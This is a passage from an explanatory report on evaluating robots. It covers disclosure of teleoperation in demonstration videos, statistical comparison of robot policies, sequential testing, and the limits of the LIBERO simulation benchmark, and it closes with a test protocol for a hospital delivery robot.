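The most reliable robots do simple tasks in places arranged to suit them. Vulcan, for instance, is a fixed arm in an area without people, and it calls for help with the rare items it can't handle. Epoch AI concludes that the humanoid form is rarely the best choice for industrial work. Homes are much harder for robots, and none in the review could clean a whole kitchen. Figure's robot could load plates and glasses into a dishwasher, but not forks and knives.

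Published deployment figures are still rare. BMW says that in a ten-month pilot in 2025, Figure's robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, according to Market Business News. That is about 72 parts an hour, in an area where BMW had added safety barriers. DYNA's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten businesses in three months. Both totals are good evidence of useful work, but calculating a success rate for BMW's pilot would also require the number of parts the robot dropped or misplaced. Adcock said in May 2026 that Figure was building 60 to 70 humanoids a week, but that figure doesn't show how many are doing useful work. AFP reported in June that other prominent placements, such as Boston Dynamics' Atlas at Hyundai, were still trials.

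### What demonstrations are good for

A teleoperated demonstration can still show progress in hardware. If a person can serve drinks by controlling Optimus remotely, the robot's hands are good enough for the job, and engineers know that the remaining problem is mostly software.

Demonstrations also help companies raise money for research. Figure raised more than $700 million between its founding in 2022 and April 2025, according to Fortune, and had more than $1 billion in cash by May 2026. Some of that money paid for the 30-home evaluation, from which the public can learn far more than from the earlier videos. But investors who overestimate a robot because of a misleading video may lose money, and more careful companies may struggle to compete for funds.

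Teleoperation can also be a useful service. A customer who wants clean dishes may not mind whether a person or a program controls the robot, if they have agreed to let an operator see the kitchen. Recordings of the operator's work can help train the software. Physical Intelligence's staff steered a robot through 176 successful examples of turning a sock inside out, about eight hours of data, before it could do the task itself. The objection to hidden teleoperation is that viewers credit the software with the operator's skill.

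At a minimum, a maker should disclose who controlled the robot in each scene, the playback speed, how many attempts the crew made and how many succeeded. It should also disclose whether the robot had trained in that room or with those objects, and what people did to help before or during the attempt. A caption could cover this in a few lines: "The robot acted autonomously and is shown at normal speed. It succeeded in three of eight attempts; this is the sixth. It trained in other kitchens with other dishes. A person opened the dishwasher." If a person controls the robot in some scenes, a label saying so should appear in those scenes, so that it remains when someone shares only part of the video.

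## How robot-learning laboratories count successes

Robotics researchers usually publish a success rate with their videos, so readers don't have to guess it from a single clip. But a published rate can also mislead if the researchers ran only a few trials or started one robot from easier positions than another. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) complain that papers often give little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or what counted as success. They illustrate the problem with tests of their own robots.

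Most robot-learning laboratory tests compare two policies. A researcher who has changed the training method wants to know whether the new policy performs better than the old one, though neither may be close to ready for customers. A confidence bound on one robot's success rate doesn't directly show which policy is better.

### Shirts, pancakes and a rearranged laboratory

In one test, two robot arms had to fold a T-shirt three times and centre it on a table. The researchers ran two policies 25 times each, five times from each of five starting positions. Policy A succeeded in 72% of its runs and policy B in 80%. Both policies succeeded in every run from three of the positions. From the other two, A succeeded in 3 of its 10 runs and B in 5 of 10.

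The choice of starting positions could therefore have decided the result. If the researchers had tested A only from two easy positions and B only from the two hard ones, A would have scored 100% and B 50%, even though B did better overall.

The researchers later reorganised the laboratory and ran policy A eight more times from four of the same starting positions. It failed every time. Before the reorganisation, it had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from those positions. If the reorganisation had made no difference and the 13 successes had fallen at random among the 28 runs, the chance of none falling among the last eight would be about 0.2%. Something in the room that affected the policy had almost certainly changed. The researchers could rule out the starting positions as the cause because they had recorded and reused them.

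A third test involved flipping a pancake and serving it on a plate. An evaluator recorded each step as well as the final result.

| Step | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked up both spatulas | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
| Flipped the pancake | 18 of 18 | 16 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
| Picked up the pancake | 15 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 5 of 23 |
| Completed the whole task | 15 of 18 | 11 of 17 | 4 of 23 |

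Policy C's overall success rate was only 17%, but it flipped the pancake every time, and 18 of its 19 failures came when it tried to lift the pancake afterwards. An engineer can use this breakdown to see which step to work on, but it is of little use to someone who needs the robot to complete the whole task.

### How to make a comparison fair

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing a detailed success criterion before the trials. Three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called the run a failure and the third a success. The criterion "The robot poured the ice into the sink" is too vague to resolve the disagreement, but also requiring the cup to end up upright on the table would resolve it. They suggest that the person who designs the task should write the criterion and someone else should apply it, because a second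 person is more likely to notice gaps in the wording.

To match starting conditions, an evaluator can overlay a transparent image of the intended scene on the live camera feed and move the objects until the two line up. The evaluator should also alternate between policies within a session, because if one runs in the morning and the other in the afternoon, a change in the light could be mistaken for a difference in skill.

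The comparison should also be blind, since a researcher who hopes the new policy will win may judge a doubtful run generously. People who recorded the training examples shouldn't evaluate the policies, because they know how to arrange the robot and its surroundings for the best chance of success and might do so without meaning to.

Researchers should describe the failures and how often each kind occurred. In a test of six policies that pushed a bowl across a table, one policy missed the bowl nine times, while three others never did. Successful runs can also differ a lot, but a plain success rate counts them all the same. One policy pushed the bowl into place in four seconds on its smoothest run, but on its least smooth run it waved about above the bowl first and took 15 seconds.

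Some of this scoring can be automatic. For the bowl task, the researchers wrote a rule that whenever the robot's hand touched something, the hand had to be above a certain height, so that it wouldn't scrape the table. A program then calculated from the sensor readings whether each run broke the rule, and by how much. This saves work for the evaluator, but it is harder with a pancake, because the robot's own sensors don't record the pancake's position.

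### Why 20 trials each can't separate similar policies

Even a carefully matched comparison may have too few trials to show which policy is better. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran a blind comparison of two policies for picking up an energy bar and placing it on a tray. They ran each policy 20 times, twice from each of ten starting positions. Policy A succeeded 13 times and policy B 14 times.

Fisher's exact test is a standard way to compare the success counts of two policies. It takes the total number of successes as fixed and calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least as unevenly as observed between two equally good policies. Here, policy A succeeded in 13 of 20 runs and policy B in 14 of 20, for a total of 27 successes. Because 27 is odd, 13 and 14 is the most even split possible, so chance would always produce a gap at least this large. The result is therefore no evidence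 that B is better.

A had 13 successes, so B would have needed 19 to pass the usual 5% significance threshold. With 18, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 13% of the time.

The next table shows how many trials of each policy a researcher needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. It assumes that policy A's true success rate is 65% and uses the usual normal approximation.

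| True success rate of policy B | Trials of each policy |
|---|---|
| 70% | About 1,380 |
| 75% | About 330 |
| 85% | About 73 |
| 95% | About 27 |

If two policies had true success rates of 65% and 70%, the worse one would score higher in about 30% of experiments with 20 trials per policy. A laboratory that adopted the higher-scoring policy would often choose the wrong one, and might then publish an explanation for an improvement that did not exist.

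It is also a mistake to compare policies by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. The 95% intervals for 13 and 19 successes out of 20 overlap, at roughly 41–85% and 75–100%, but Fisher's test still finds a statistically significant difference. However, as Vincent and colleagues point out, such a test can show which policy is better without showing whether either is any good. A rise from 5% to 10% and a rise from 90% to 95% give the same odds ratio, the measure of difference that goes with these tests, even though only the second results in a robot that someone might want to use.

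The energy-bar trials still showed how the policies fail. Six of A's seven failures came from failing to grasp the bar or dropping it too early. B picked up the bar in all 20 runs but failed six times afterwards, when it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. Chance would produce a difference this large in grasping failures only about 2% of the time. However, the researchers noticed this pattern after the runs, so they would need new trials to confirm it.

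### Toyota's study of multitask policies

The Toyota Research Institute used most of these remedies in the large blind study that appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in Science Robotics in 2026. The researchers first trained a policy, which they call a large behavior model, on about 1,700 hours of examples of many tasks, a third of them their own. They then trained it further on a single task. For comparison, they trained another policy from scratch on that task alone.

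*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* describes real-world trials arranged in bundles. For each bundle, an evaluator set up one starting scene using an image overlay, ran every policy once in random order, and restored the scene after each run. Changes in light during the day therefore affected all the policies about equally. Each policy had 50 runs per task under each set of conditions.

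The researchers also had people who had not run the trials check the scoring of about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs, including some from earlier rounds. These reviewers disagreed with the recorded result in 2.3% of the runs they checked, and with 6.3% of the answers to more detailed questions about individual steps. Errors of that size hardly matter when one policy succeeds twice as often as another, but they would matter in a test of whether a robot is 99% reliable.

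On five new and difficult real-world tasks, the policies with broad training did better overall than those trained from scratch. They succeeded significantly more often on two tasks and completed significantly more steps on four. One task was to core and slice an apple, then wipe the knife and put it away. Another was to set a breakfast table, which the policy trained from scratch never managed. A policy with broad training did better on that task even with only 15% of the task's own training examples.

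Broad training helped more when conditions changed. The researchers tested the policies in simulation on 16 tasks that had been part of the broad training. Under normal conditions, the specialised policy did significantly better on three tasks than the policy trained from scratch. When the lighting, colours and camera positions were unfamiliar, it did significantly better on ten. Without the extra training on a single task, the multitask policy was not consistently better than the one trained from scratch.

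Fifty trials of each policy are many by the field's standards. But when success rates are near one half, they give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 28 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. So the policies could still have differed greatly on tasks where the researchers found no significant difference. The researchers warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

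Careful testing revealed problems in the researchers' own study. On one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the specialised policy succeeded in only 33.5% of 200 runs, and in 89 runs the robot never moved from its starting position. After the evaluation, the researchers also found that a programming error had scaled some of the training data wrongly. Repeating the real-world trials would have cost too much, so they checked the error's effect in simulation. The effect was small under normal conditions, but the corrected policy did better under changed conditions, which suggests that the error had made broad training look slightly less useful than it is.

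The study is strong evidence that broad training helps, but it doesn't show how reliable the robots would be in a kitchen. The researchers made the tasks hard enough for policies to succeed about half the time, because two policies that always succeed, or always fail, can't be told apart. The success rates therefore depend on the difficulty they chose. When varying the real-world conditions, they also avoided changes that would make the robot fail from many starting positions. That was sensible for comparing policies, but a robot in a household would encounter such changes.

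The results also apply only to the policies the researchers trained. Training involves randomness, so repeating it with the same data would produce a somewhat different policy. The researchers did not measure how much this affects the results, because they would have had to train and test many versions of each policy.

### RoboArena's comparisons across laboratories

A single laboratory can control its conditions closely but can't easily supply hundreds of different rooms and objects. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spread evaluation across seven universities that had the same kind of robot arm. Each evaluator chose the scene and the task, and conditions had to be fair only within each pair of runs.

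A central server gave each evaluator two policies chosen at random from a pool of seven. The evaluator arranged objects, wrote an instruction for the robot, and ran the policies one after the other from closely matched starting conditions, without knowing which policies they were. The evaluator gave each a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the better one, and explained the choice in writing. The preference added information because evaluators often gave both policies the same score but clearly preferred one, for example because it moved more confidently.

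To turn the preferences into a ranking, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each policy an ability score θ, and the probability that policy A beats policy B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B))).

If policy A's score is one point higher than policy B's, A should win about 73% of the time. A computer finds the scores that best fit all the recorded preferences. Atreya and colleagues extended the model to account for task difficulty, because a preference is weak evidence of which policy is better when the task is so hard that both fail. Their version also allows for policies that are especially good at certain tasks.

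The evaluators collected 612 paired comparisons. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five policies on each task, for 4,284 runs in total. The ranking from the pairs matched the ranking from all the runs better than the ranking from a conventional evaluation did. In the conventional evaluation, researchers had run each policy 44 times on 17 fixed tasks. About 100 pairs were enough for a good match.

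This comparison somewhat favours RoboArena. The full ranking included the paired runs and used the same tasks, so the two were bound to agree to some extent, whereas the conventional evaluation used different tasks. The result is good evidence that a small, fixed set of tasks can be a poor measure of a policy meant for general use, but weaker evidence that RoboArena's ranking would match one based on tasks someone else chose.

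RoboArena comes closer to everyday use than the Toyota study in one respect, because the policies had to work in many scenes that their developers had not arranged. But the evaluators were robotics researchers working with one type of robot arm, and they could choose tasks they thought the policies had some chance of doing. A household can't choose its chores to suit the robot. If evaluators choose harder tasks as policies improve, the average score could stay the same.

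The free choice of tasks also makes it hard to tell why a policy fails, because the lighting, objects and instructions all change at once. Atreya and colleagues recommend smaller controlled experiments to find the cause. They have not tested what would happen if an evaluator deliberately gave false preferences. Such false preferences could become a problem if companies start using the rankings in marketing.

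### Stopping a test early

Real-world trials are slow, so evaluators want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But checking the results repeatedly with an ordinary test raises the chance of a false positive. If two policies are equally good and the evaluator applies a 5% test at five evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%, and it keeps rising with more checks. Sequential testing lets the evaluator check after every trial because its threshold accounts for the repeated checks.

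Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, propose a sequential method called N-SCORE, which works like a series of bets on the new policy. The evaluator starts with a total of 1. In each round, both policies attempt the task and receive scores between 0 and 1, and the evaluator multiplies the total by

1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score).

The stake ξ is a number between 0 and 1. The evaluator can adjust it using earlier results, but must set it before seeing the next ones. If the total reaches 20, the evaluator stops and concludes, at the 5% significance level, that the new policy is better.

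Suppose the only scores are 0 for failure and 1 for success, and the stake is always 0.5. The total grows by half if only the new policy succeeds, halves if only the old one succeeds, and stays the same if they get the same result. Eight wins for the new policy with no losses bring the total to 25.6, which is enough to stop. With one loss, the evaluator needs ten wins.

The method keeps false positives below 5% because, if the new policy is no better, each bet is at best fair and the expected total never rises above 1. If the total had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, an evaluator who stopped there would have an expected total of more than 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible. For a different error rate α, the threshold is 1/α.

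Snyder and colleagues applied several methods to the recorded results of the Toyota study to see how soon the evaluators could have stopped testing. The table covers five real-world and five simulated tasks and includes the runs of both policies. STEP is an earlier sequential method that works only with results recorded as success or failure.

| Method | Real-world runs | Simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
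| Fixed number of trials | 500 | 2,000 |
| STEP, success or failure | 376 | 1,280 |
| N-SCORE, success or failure | 388 | 1,488 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 286 | 598 |

The largest saving is 70% in simulation, where trials take little effort, and 43% on real robots, which still spares evaluators a lot of time. Some comparisons remained undecided. Both methods reached a decision on only two of the five real-world tasks when runs were scored as success or failure, but N-SCORE reached a decision on four when runs earned partial credit. The results for installing a bicycle brake rotor were still too similar to tell the policies apart after all 50 runs of each.

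Much of the saving comes from partial credit, which measures progress rather than completion. Suppose one policy always completes exactly seven of eight steps, while another completes all eight half the time and none otherwise. The first makes more progress on average, 88% against 50%, and N-SCORE would correctly show this. But a customer would prefer the second, because the first never finishes the job. Partial credit helps researchers choose what to develop further, but a buyer needs the success rate.

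### Ranking several policies

The risk of error grows when researchers rank many policies. Seven policies form 21 pairs, so if all seven were equally good and each pair had a 5% chance of a false result, a researcher would expect about one false difference. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk among the pairs. To keep the chance of any error in the ranking below 10%, researchers allow each of the 21 pairs a risk of about 0.5%. In N-SCORE, this raises the threshold for each pair from 10 to 210, which takes many more trials to reach.

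*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of trials needed. Once the evaluator has settled one pair of policies, that pair's share of the allowed risk of error passes to the undecided pairs, which lowers their thresholds. The program also chooses which policy to run next, favouring the comparisons it can probably settle soonest. If A beats B and B beats C, it ranks A above C without further trials.

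Researchers can also give the program a guess at the ranking, for example from a simulation. A bad guess may waste trials, but it doesn't raise the risk of a wrong ranking. Even an accurate guess may not save many trials. In a towel-folding experiment, one reduced real-world trials from 204 to 195.

AnyRank needed about half as many runs as the Bonferroni correction to produce a complete ranking of four RoboArena policies. The reduction is often smaller. With artificial data for five policies and at most 500 trials of each, AnyRank needed 1,102 runs instead of 1,170.

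AnyRank also groups policies together when there is too little evidence to rank them separately. After 5,106 runs of seven RoboArena policies, it put five in a joint first group, followed by the other two in order. The Bradley–Terry method behind the RoboArena leaderboard ranked all seven from first to last, but two pairs of policies had swapped places since 2,450 runs. A reader could easily mistake such a swap for a developer's progress.

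Badithela and colleagues go further and claim a 90% chance that the leaderboard method was wrong to place a policy called PG-Diff above one called π0-FAST. This claim is too strong, because their method limits how often rankings contain an error over many repeated evaluations. It does not give the probability that a particular ranking is right. They also ranked the policies by average progress, while the leaderboard method used evaluators' preferences, so the two methods could disagree even with unlimited data. The objection to ranking near-equal policies without marking them as tied is still sound.

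N-SCORE and AnyRank, like the bounds for a single robot, need independent trials under constant conditions. An evaluator can roughly meet these requirements in a laboratory by choosing starting scenes at random and alternating between policies. With a sequential test, the evaluators of the shirt-folding policies might have reached a valid conclusion in fewer trials before they reorganised the room, but policy A would still have failed all eight runs afterwards.

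## High scores on a fixed benchmark: the LIBERO case

Many laboratories also test policies in simulation, where nobody has to reset the scene. They commonly use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles bowls, bottles, drawers and other household objects. Recent policies succeed in more than 95% of trials, often in tests of 2,000 trials. Even with that many trials, the score can reflect favorable conditions, as a showcase does, because the test scenes closely match the training scenes.

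### What a LIBERO score measures

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark to study how a robot can learn one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Each of its 130 tasks has a written instruction and 50 demonstrations that people recorded by steering the arm. Most researchers now use 40 of the tasks, in four suites of ten. In the Spatial suite, the robot must move whichever of two identical bowls is in the stated place. The Object suite has a different target object in each task, the Goal suite has ten goals in the same scene, and the Long suite has tasks with several steps.

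Most of the policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers train a policy on the examples and then test it 50 times on each of the same tasks. Only the objects' starting positions vary, and only slightly. In a scene file that Liu and colleagues print, the bowl starts within a square 5 centimetres wide, always at the same angle. According to *SynthDemo-RL* (2026), the test positions differ from those in the training examples but come from the same distribution.

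The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists LIBERO scores from 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT to 98.6% for SimVLA. Some of the top models had no earlier training on robot data, so LIBERO can no longer show what such training adds.

*RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a version of the model ABot-M0 succeeded in 1,935 of 2,000 trials. The 95% lower bound on its success rate is about 96%, but this applies only when objects start within a few centimetres of their positions in training. Like a clean run on Tesla's prepared route, the result is weak evidence of reliability under other conditions.

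Even the time limit favours policies that copy the examples. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) points out that a widely used version of the test software sets the limit just above the length of the longest example. In the Long suite this leaves as few as 15 steps to spare, so a robot that drops something and tries again may run out of time.

### LIBERO-PRO: moving the objects

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed one feature of the tasks at a time and ran three models 50 times per task. The table gives the range of their average success rates across the four suites.

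| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93–99% | 82–98% | 93–98% |
| Objects' appearance | 81–98% | 79–95% | 92–98% |
| Rephrased instruction | 96–98% | 82–97% | 93–97% |
| Surroundings | 0–98% | 27–60% | 46–73% |
| Objects' positions | 0% | About 0% | 8–38% |
| A different task | 0% | 0% | 0–1% |

OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the objects were more than 0.2 units from their usual places, and π0.5 failed beyond 0.4. If the units are the simulator's metres, 0.2 is 20 centimetres. A shift that large is far outside the range in the training examples, though a person would hardly notice the difference.

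The best result for moved objects was π0.5's 38% in the Goal suite, an average over four tasks where the model succeeded 88–98% of the time and six where it never succeeded. It may have adapted to the new positions in those four tasks, or the move may have mattered less there.

Zhou and colleagues also put a tin of alphabet soup in place of the salad dressing that the robot was supposed to pick up. The arm made the same movement and tried to pick up the soup. In another run, it fetched the salad dressing when the instruction was just "xxx". Zhou and colleagues conclude that high LIBERO scores mostly reflect memorised movements. These runs illustrate the problem clearly, but they come from a single task.

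### LIBERO-Plus: seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models: OpenVLA, three versions of OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST, Nora, WorldVLA, UniVLA and RIPT-VLA. The table shows the success rates of four of them.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 85.5% | 95.2% |
| Camera view | 59.7% | 15.8% | 66.4% | 4.3% |
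| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 24.8% | 50.3% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 70.3% | 34.3% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 75.8% | 25.3% |
| Instruction wording | 81.5% | 61.0% | 63.3% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 73.0% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 67.7% | 80.0% |

Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, but some moved the camera up to twice as far away. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera succeeded only 16.8% of the time when the main camera was moved.

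The original OpenVLA scored only 76.5% on unchanged LIBERO, so the "OpenVLA" that Zhou and colleagues tested was probably OpenVLA-OFT. If so, the same model scored 0% in their study when objects moved and 77.1% in LIBERO-Plus when the layout changed. The layout changes in LIBERO-Plus include added clutter, which generally did less harm than moving the target, and its object moves may also have been shorter. A score for "changed positions" therefore means little unless the researchers also report how far they moved the objects.

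The published LIBERO-Plus benchmark has 10,030 altered tasks. Fei and colleagues started with 14,000 and removed those that all or most of their baseline models solved, so the benchmark is somewhat harder than a random sample of the changes would be. OpenVLA-OFT scored 69.6% on it.

Newer models do much better. The version of ABot-M0 in *RoboSeed* scored 80% on the same tasks without extra training. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a model that scored 98.2% on LIBERO and 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, though changed viewpoints and large rearrangements remain difficult for it.

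Training on the kinds of changes used in a test can raise a model's score. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied examples, which raised its LIBERO-Plus score from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its score with changed camera views rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. But the same software generated the training and test variations, and their camera angles differed by only 5 degrees. The gain shows that varied training helps with similar variations, but it is weaker evidence that such training helps with changes the software can't produce.

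### Removing or replacing the instruction

Researchers can test whether a policy needs its instruction by deleting the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this with three models. Each cell shows the success rate with the instruction, then without it.

| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.4% → 98.2% | 98.8% → 26.8% | 98.2% → 56.6% |
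| Spatial | 97.6% → 83.2% | 96.8% → 28.0% | 98.8% → 68.2% |
| Long | 94.5% → 85.0% | 85.2% → 15.6% | 92.4% → 71.6% |
| Goal | 97.9% → 10.0% | 95.8% → 3.4% | 98.0% → 10.2% |

In the Goal suite all ten tasks share a scene, so a policy that always did the same task would score 10%, about what two of the models managed. In the other suites, the scene often gives away the task. OpenVLA-OFT's 98.2% in the Object suite shows that it didn't need the instruction there, but not that it would ignore one that mattered. (Fei and colleagues also found OpenVLA-OFT almost unaffected in the Object suite, but they saw a significant drop only in the Long suite.)

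A better test is to keep the scene the same but give the robot a different instruction that it could carry out there. Fang and colleagues built 50 such tasks, called LIBERO-CF, and counted how often the robot did the new task and how often it did the old one instead.

| Model | Did the new task | Did the old task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

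When given an unfamiliar instruction, the robots usually completed the task from training. If they had only misunderstood the instruction, they might have picked up any object or none. Fang and colleagues then removed the old target object from one set of scenes and repeated the new instructions. The average success rate rose from 20% to 40%, so in many of the earlier failures the robot had the skill but went for the familiar object.

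The instruction does have some influence, and Fang and colleagues found a way to strengthen it. They calculate one movement with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerate the difference:

a = a_without + ω × (a_with − a_without),

where ω sets how much weight the instruction gets. With a separately trained model supplying the movement without an instruction, this raised π0.5's success rate on the new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7%.

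However, when Fei and colleagues replaced all the camera images with black frames, success fell almost to zero, so the policies are not simply replaying recordings. They depend on the images, but may use them mainly to match the scene to a situation from training and repeat what the arm did then.

### A lookup method that scores 91.7%

Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, tested how well a robot could perform by only reusing movements from its training examples. They stored about 137,000 moments from those examples, each with the movements that followed it. At every step, their program finds the 13 stored moments, each from a different example, that most resemble the present one in camera images, arm position, instruction and timing. It then averages the movements that followed them, weighting each moment at distance d in proportion to e^(−d/τ), so that closer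 matches count for more. The constant τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. They used an existing image-recognition network to compare the images and did not train a policy.

This method succeeded in 91.7% of 2,000 LIBERO trials, about as often as π0-FAST in the same study. A policy can therefore score above 90% only by finding and blending examples. There is some evidence that VLA models work the same way, though this result doesn't prove it. Grachev and colleagues compared eight models, and the movements of five were closer to a simple lookup's predictions than were the movements in human examples kept out of the lookup.

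The method also scored 82.4% on 420 LIBERO-Plus tasks, ahead of seven of the nine VLA models and with the smallest drop of any policy. The best model, π0.5, scored 85.5%, but with so few tasks the gap could be due to chance. Many LIBERO-Plus changes leave the required movement roughly the same, so a program that can still recognise the nearest example will often succeed. A good score is therefore evidence of robustness to such changes, but weak evidence that a policy can work out a new movement.

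### What fixed benchmarks are good for

LIBERO's design suits its original purpose, because researchers can only find out whether a robot has forgotten an old task by testing it on that task again. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) notes that benchmarks of this kind are meant for comparing learning methods on the same data rather than for measuring general competence. A fixed set of scenes makes that comparison easy and fair.

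A LIBERO score is repeatable only if everyone uses the same trained model. Fei and colleagues measured 94.2% for π0 on standard LIBERO, while Grachev and colleagues measured 71.9% for another public version with the same name.

Simulation can also predict which policy will do better on a real robot. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) compared policies in both settings, with objects in the same starting positions. The lowest correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.897, where 1 means the results fall exactly on a straight line. An earlier simulator, in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), ranked every policy correctly on all but one of the BridgeData V2 tasks.

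Simulated success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong, because adding 20 points to every policy's simulated score wouldn't change the correlation. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy scored 9 to 31 points higher in simulation than on the real robot, although comparisons between policies still held. One model put an object in a bin in all nine simulated trials but in only three of nine real ones, because the real bin was much lighter than the simulated one and the robot easily knocked it out of place.

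Agreement can also depend on the task. *X2Real* (2026) compared one policy's success rates across tasks and found a correlation of 0.96 for general handling, but 0.74 with three precision tasks included. None of these results validates LIBERO, whose scenes come from task templates rather than measurements of a real laboratory.

### What a benchmark has to vary

To measure general ability, a benchmark needs changes that make the memorised movement wrong, such as moving the bowl well beyond its training range. New wallpaper isn't enough, because the same movement is still correct. Each scene should also allow several tasks, as in LIBERO's Goal suite, so that the robot has to use the instruction, and some of those tasks should be absent from training.

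Researchers can do part of this with LIBERO by withholding one suite from training. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a model that learned three of the suites by trial and error. Its success rate on the fourth, Long, rose from 0.4% to 39% before it had trained on any Long tasks. After training on all four suites, the model reached only 74.4% on LIBERO, well below the leaders, but the 39% is better evidence of general ability than another 98% score on familiar tasks.

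Tests should also change several things at once, as happens when someone moves a robot to another room. Fei and colleagues found that pairs of changes lowered success rates more than their separate effects would predict. For example, if each change alone left 80% of the original success rate, the two together would leave less than 64%.

Once the variations are public, developers can train on them, so evaluators need to keep generating new ones. They should also run a lookup method like the one from Grachev and colleagues on every new version. If it scores nearly as well as the best trained policy, a high score on that version could still reflect memorized examples rather than general ability.

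## What the cases share and how a test protocol can help

Tesla's 2016 video showed a single drive, while a LIBERO score often summarises 2,000 trials. Both can mislead people because the car and the simulated robots operated only in conditions close to those used to prepare or train them. The table compares what an outsider would need to know about each of the main cases before treating it as evidence of reliability.

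| Case | Who chose the conditions | Help, and whether the maker disclosed it | Trials reported | Failures counted | Domain stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's 2016 video | Tesla | Mapped route and takeovers in rehearsal, undisclosed | One drive | No | No |
| Uber's tests in Tempe | Uber | Safety driver, disclosed | About 50,000 laps | Crashes and incidents | One fixed route |
| Cruise's crash reports | City traffic | Remote operators | One crash | Dragging left out of two written reports | Not relevant |
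| Waymo's safety hub | Passengers, in mapped areas | Remote advice, disclosed | 271.3 million miles | Yes | Yes |
| Tesla's robotaxi report | Passengers, in prepared areas | Remote operators, frequency undisclosed | 3.1 million miles | Injuries only if the robotaxi made first contact | Cities named |
| Penn's quadrotors | Researchers | External cameras, mentioned in some videos | None | No | No |
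| Amazon's MK30 tests | Amazon, partly under FAA observation | Ground crews | Over 6,300 flights | No full public count | Partly |
| DARPA finals | DARPA | Remote operators, disclosed | Two runs per team | Yes, but only the better run set the ranking | Yes |
| Optimus serving drinks | Tesla | Probably remote operators, unconfirmed | One event | No | No |
| Figure's 30 homes | Figure, in homes new to the robot | Safety interventions, counted as failures | 420 attempts | Yes | Yes |
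| Toyota's policy study | Researchers, with matched scenes | Resets between runs, disclosed | 50 per policy, task and set of conditions | Yes | Yes |
| LIBERO | Benchmark designers | None | Usually 2,000 | Yes | Yes, but very narrow |

Few of these cases involve a false statement. Tesla's claim that its driver was there only for legal reasons comes closest, and Cruise's written reports left out the dragging, though one accurate sentence would have fixed either problem.

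A company can also mislead viewers without saying anything untrue. Boston Dynamics published its best takes of Atlas and then openly showed the robots crashing, but it didn't report the number of attempts. At the DARPA finals, outsiders set the course and everyone saw the falls, but two runs per team were too few to measure reliability.

More trials don't make up for the wrong test conditions, and a large number of them makes the mistake hard to notice. Ten times as many LIBERO trials would narrow the uncertainty about a policy's score, but the policy might still fail whenever someone moved the bowl. Uber's laps had a similar weakness because a safety driver was always there to correct the software.

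A protocol can prevent most of the mistakes in these cases by making the testers settle the conditions, the number of trials and the scoring before they see how the robot does, though it can't stop a company from lying about its results.

### A protocol for a hospital delivery robot

Suppose a hospital is considering a wheeled robot to carry medicines and blood samples between departments, and the maker says it is 99% reliable. Epoch AI says that robots already move goods around warehouses with high reliability, but it advises against assuming that a robot can handle a new environment unless someone has demonstrated that it can.

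The hospital first has to turn "99% reliable" into a claim that a test could contradict. The claim might be that the robot takes a locked box to the correct ward within 15 minutes, without human help, on at least 99% of trips. At 200 trips a day, a robot that only just met this standard would fail twice a day on average. That may be acceptable if a porter just has to fetch the box, but not if a patient goes without insulin.

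Safety needs a separate claim. If each trip is 400 metres long, 299 trips cover about 120 kilometres. By the rule of three, a robot that hits nobody over that distance could still hit someone every 40 kilometres on average. The hospital's robots would cover 80 kilometres a day, so they could still average two collisions a day.

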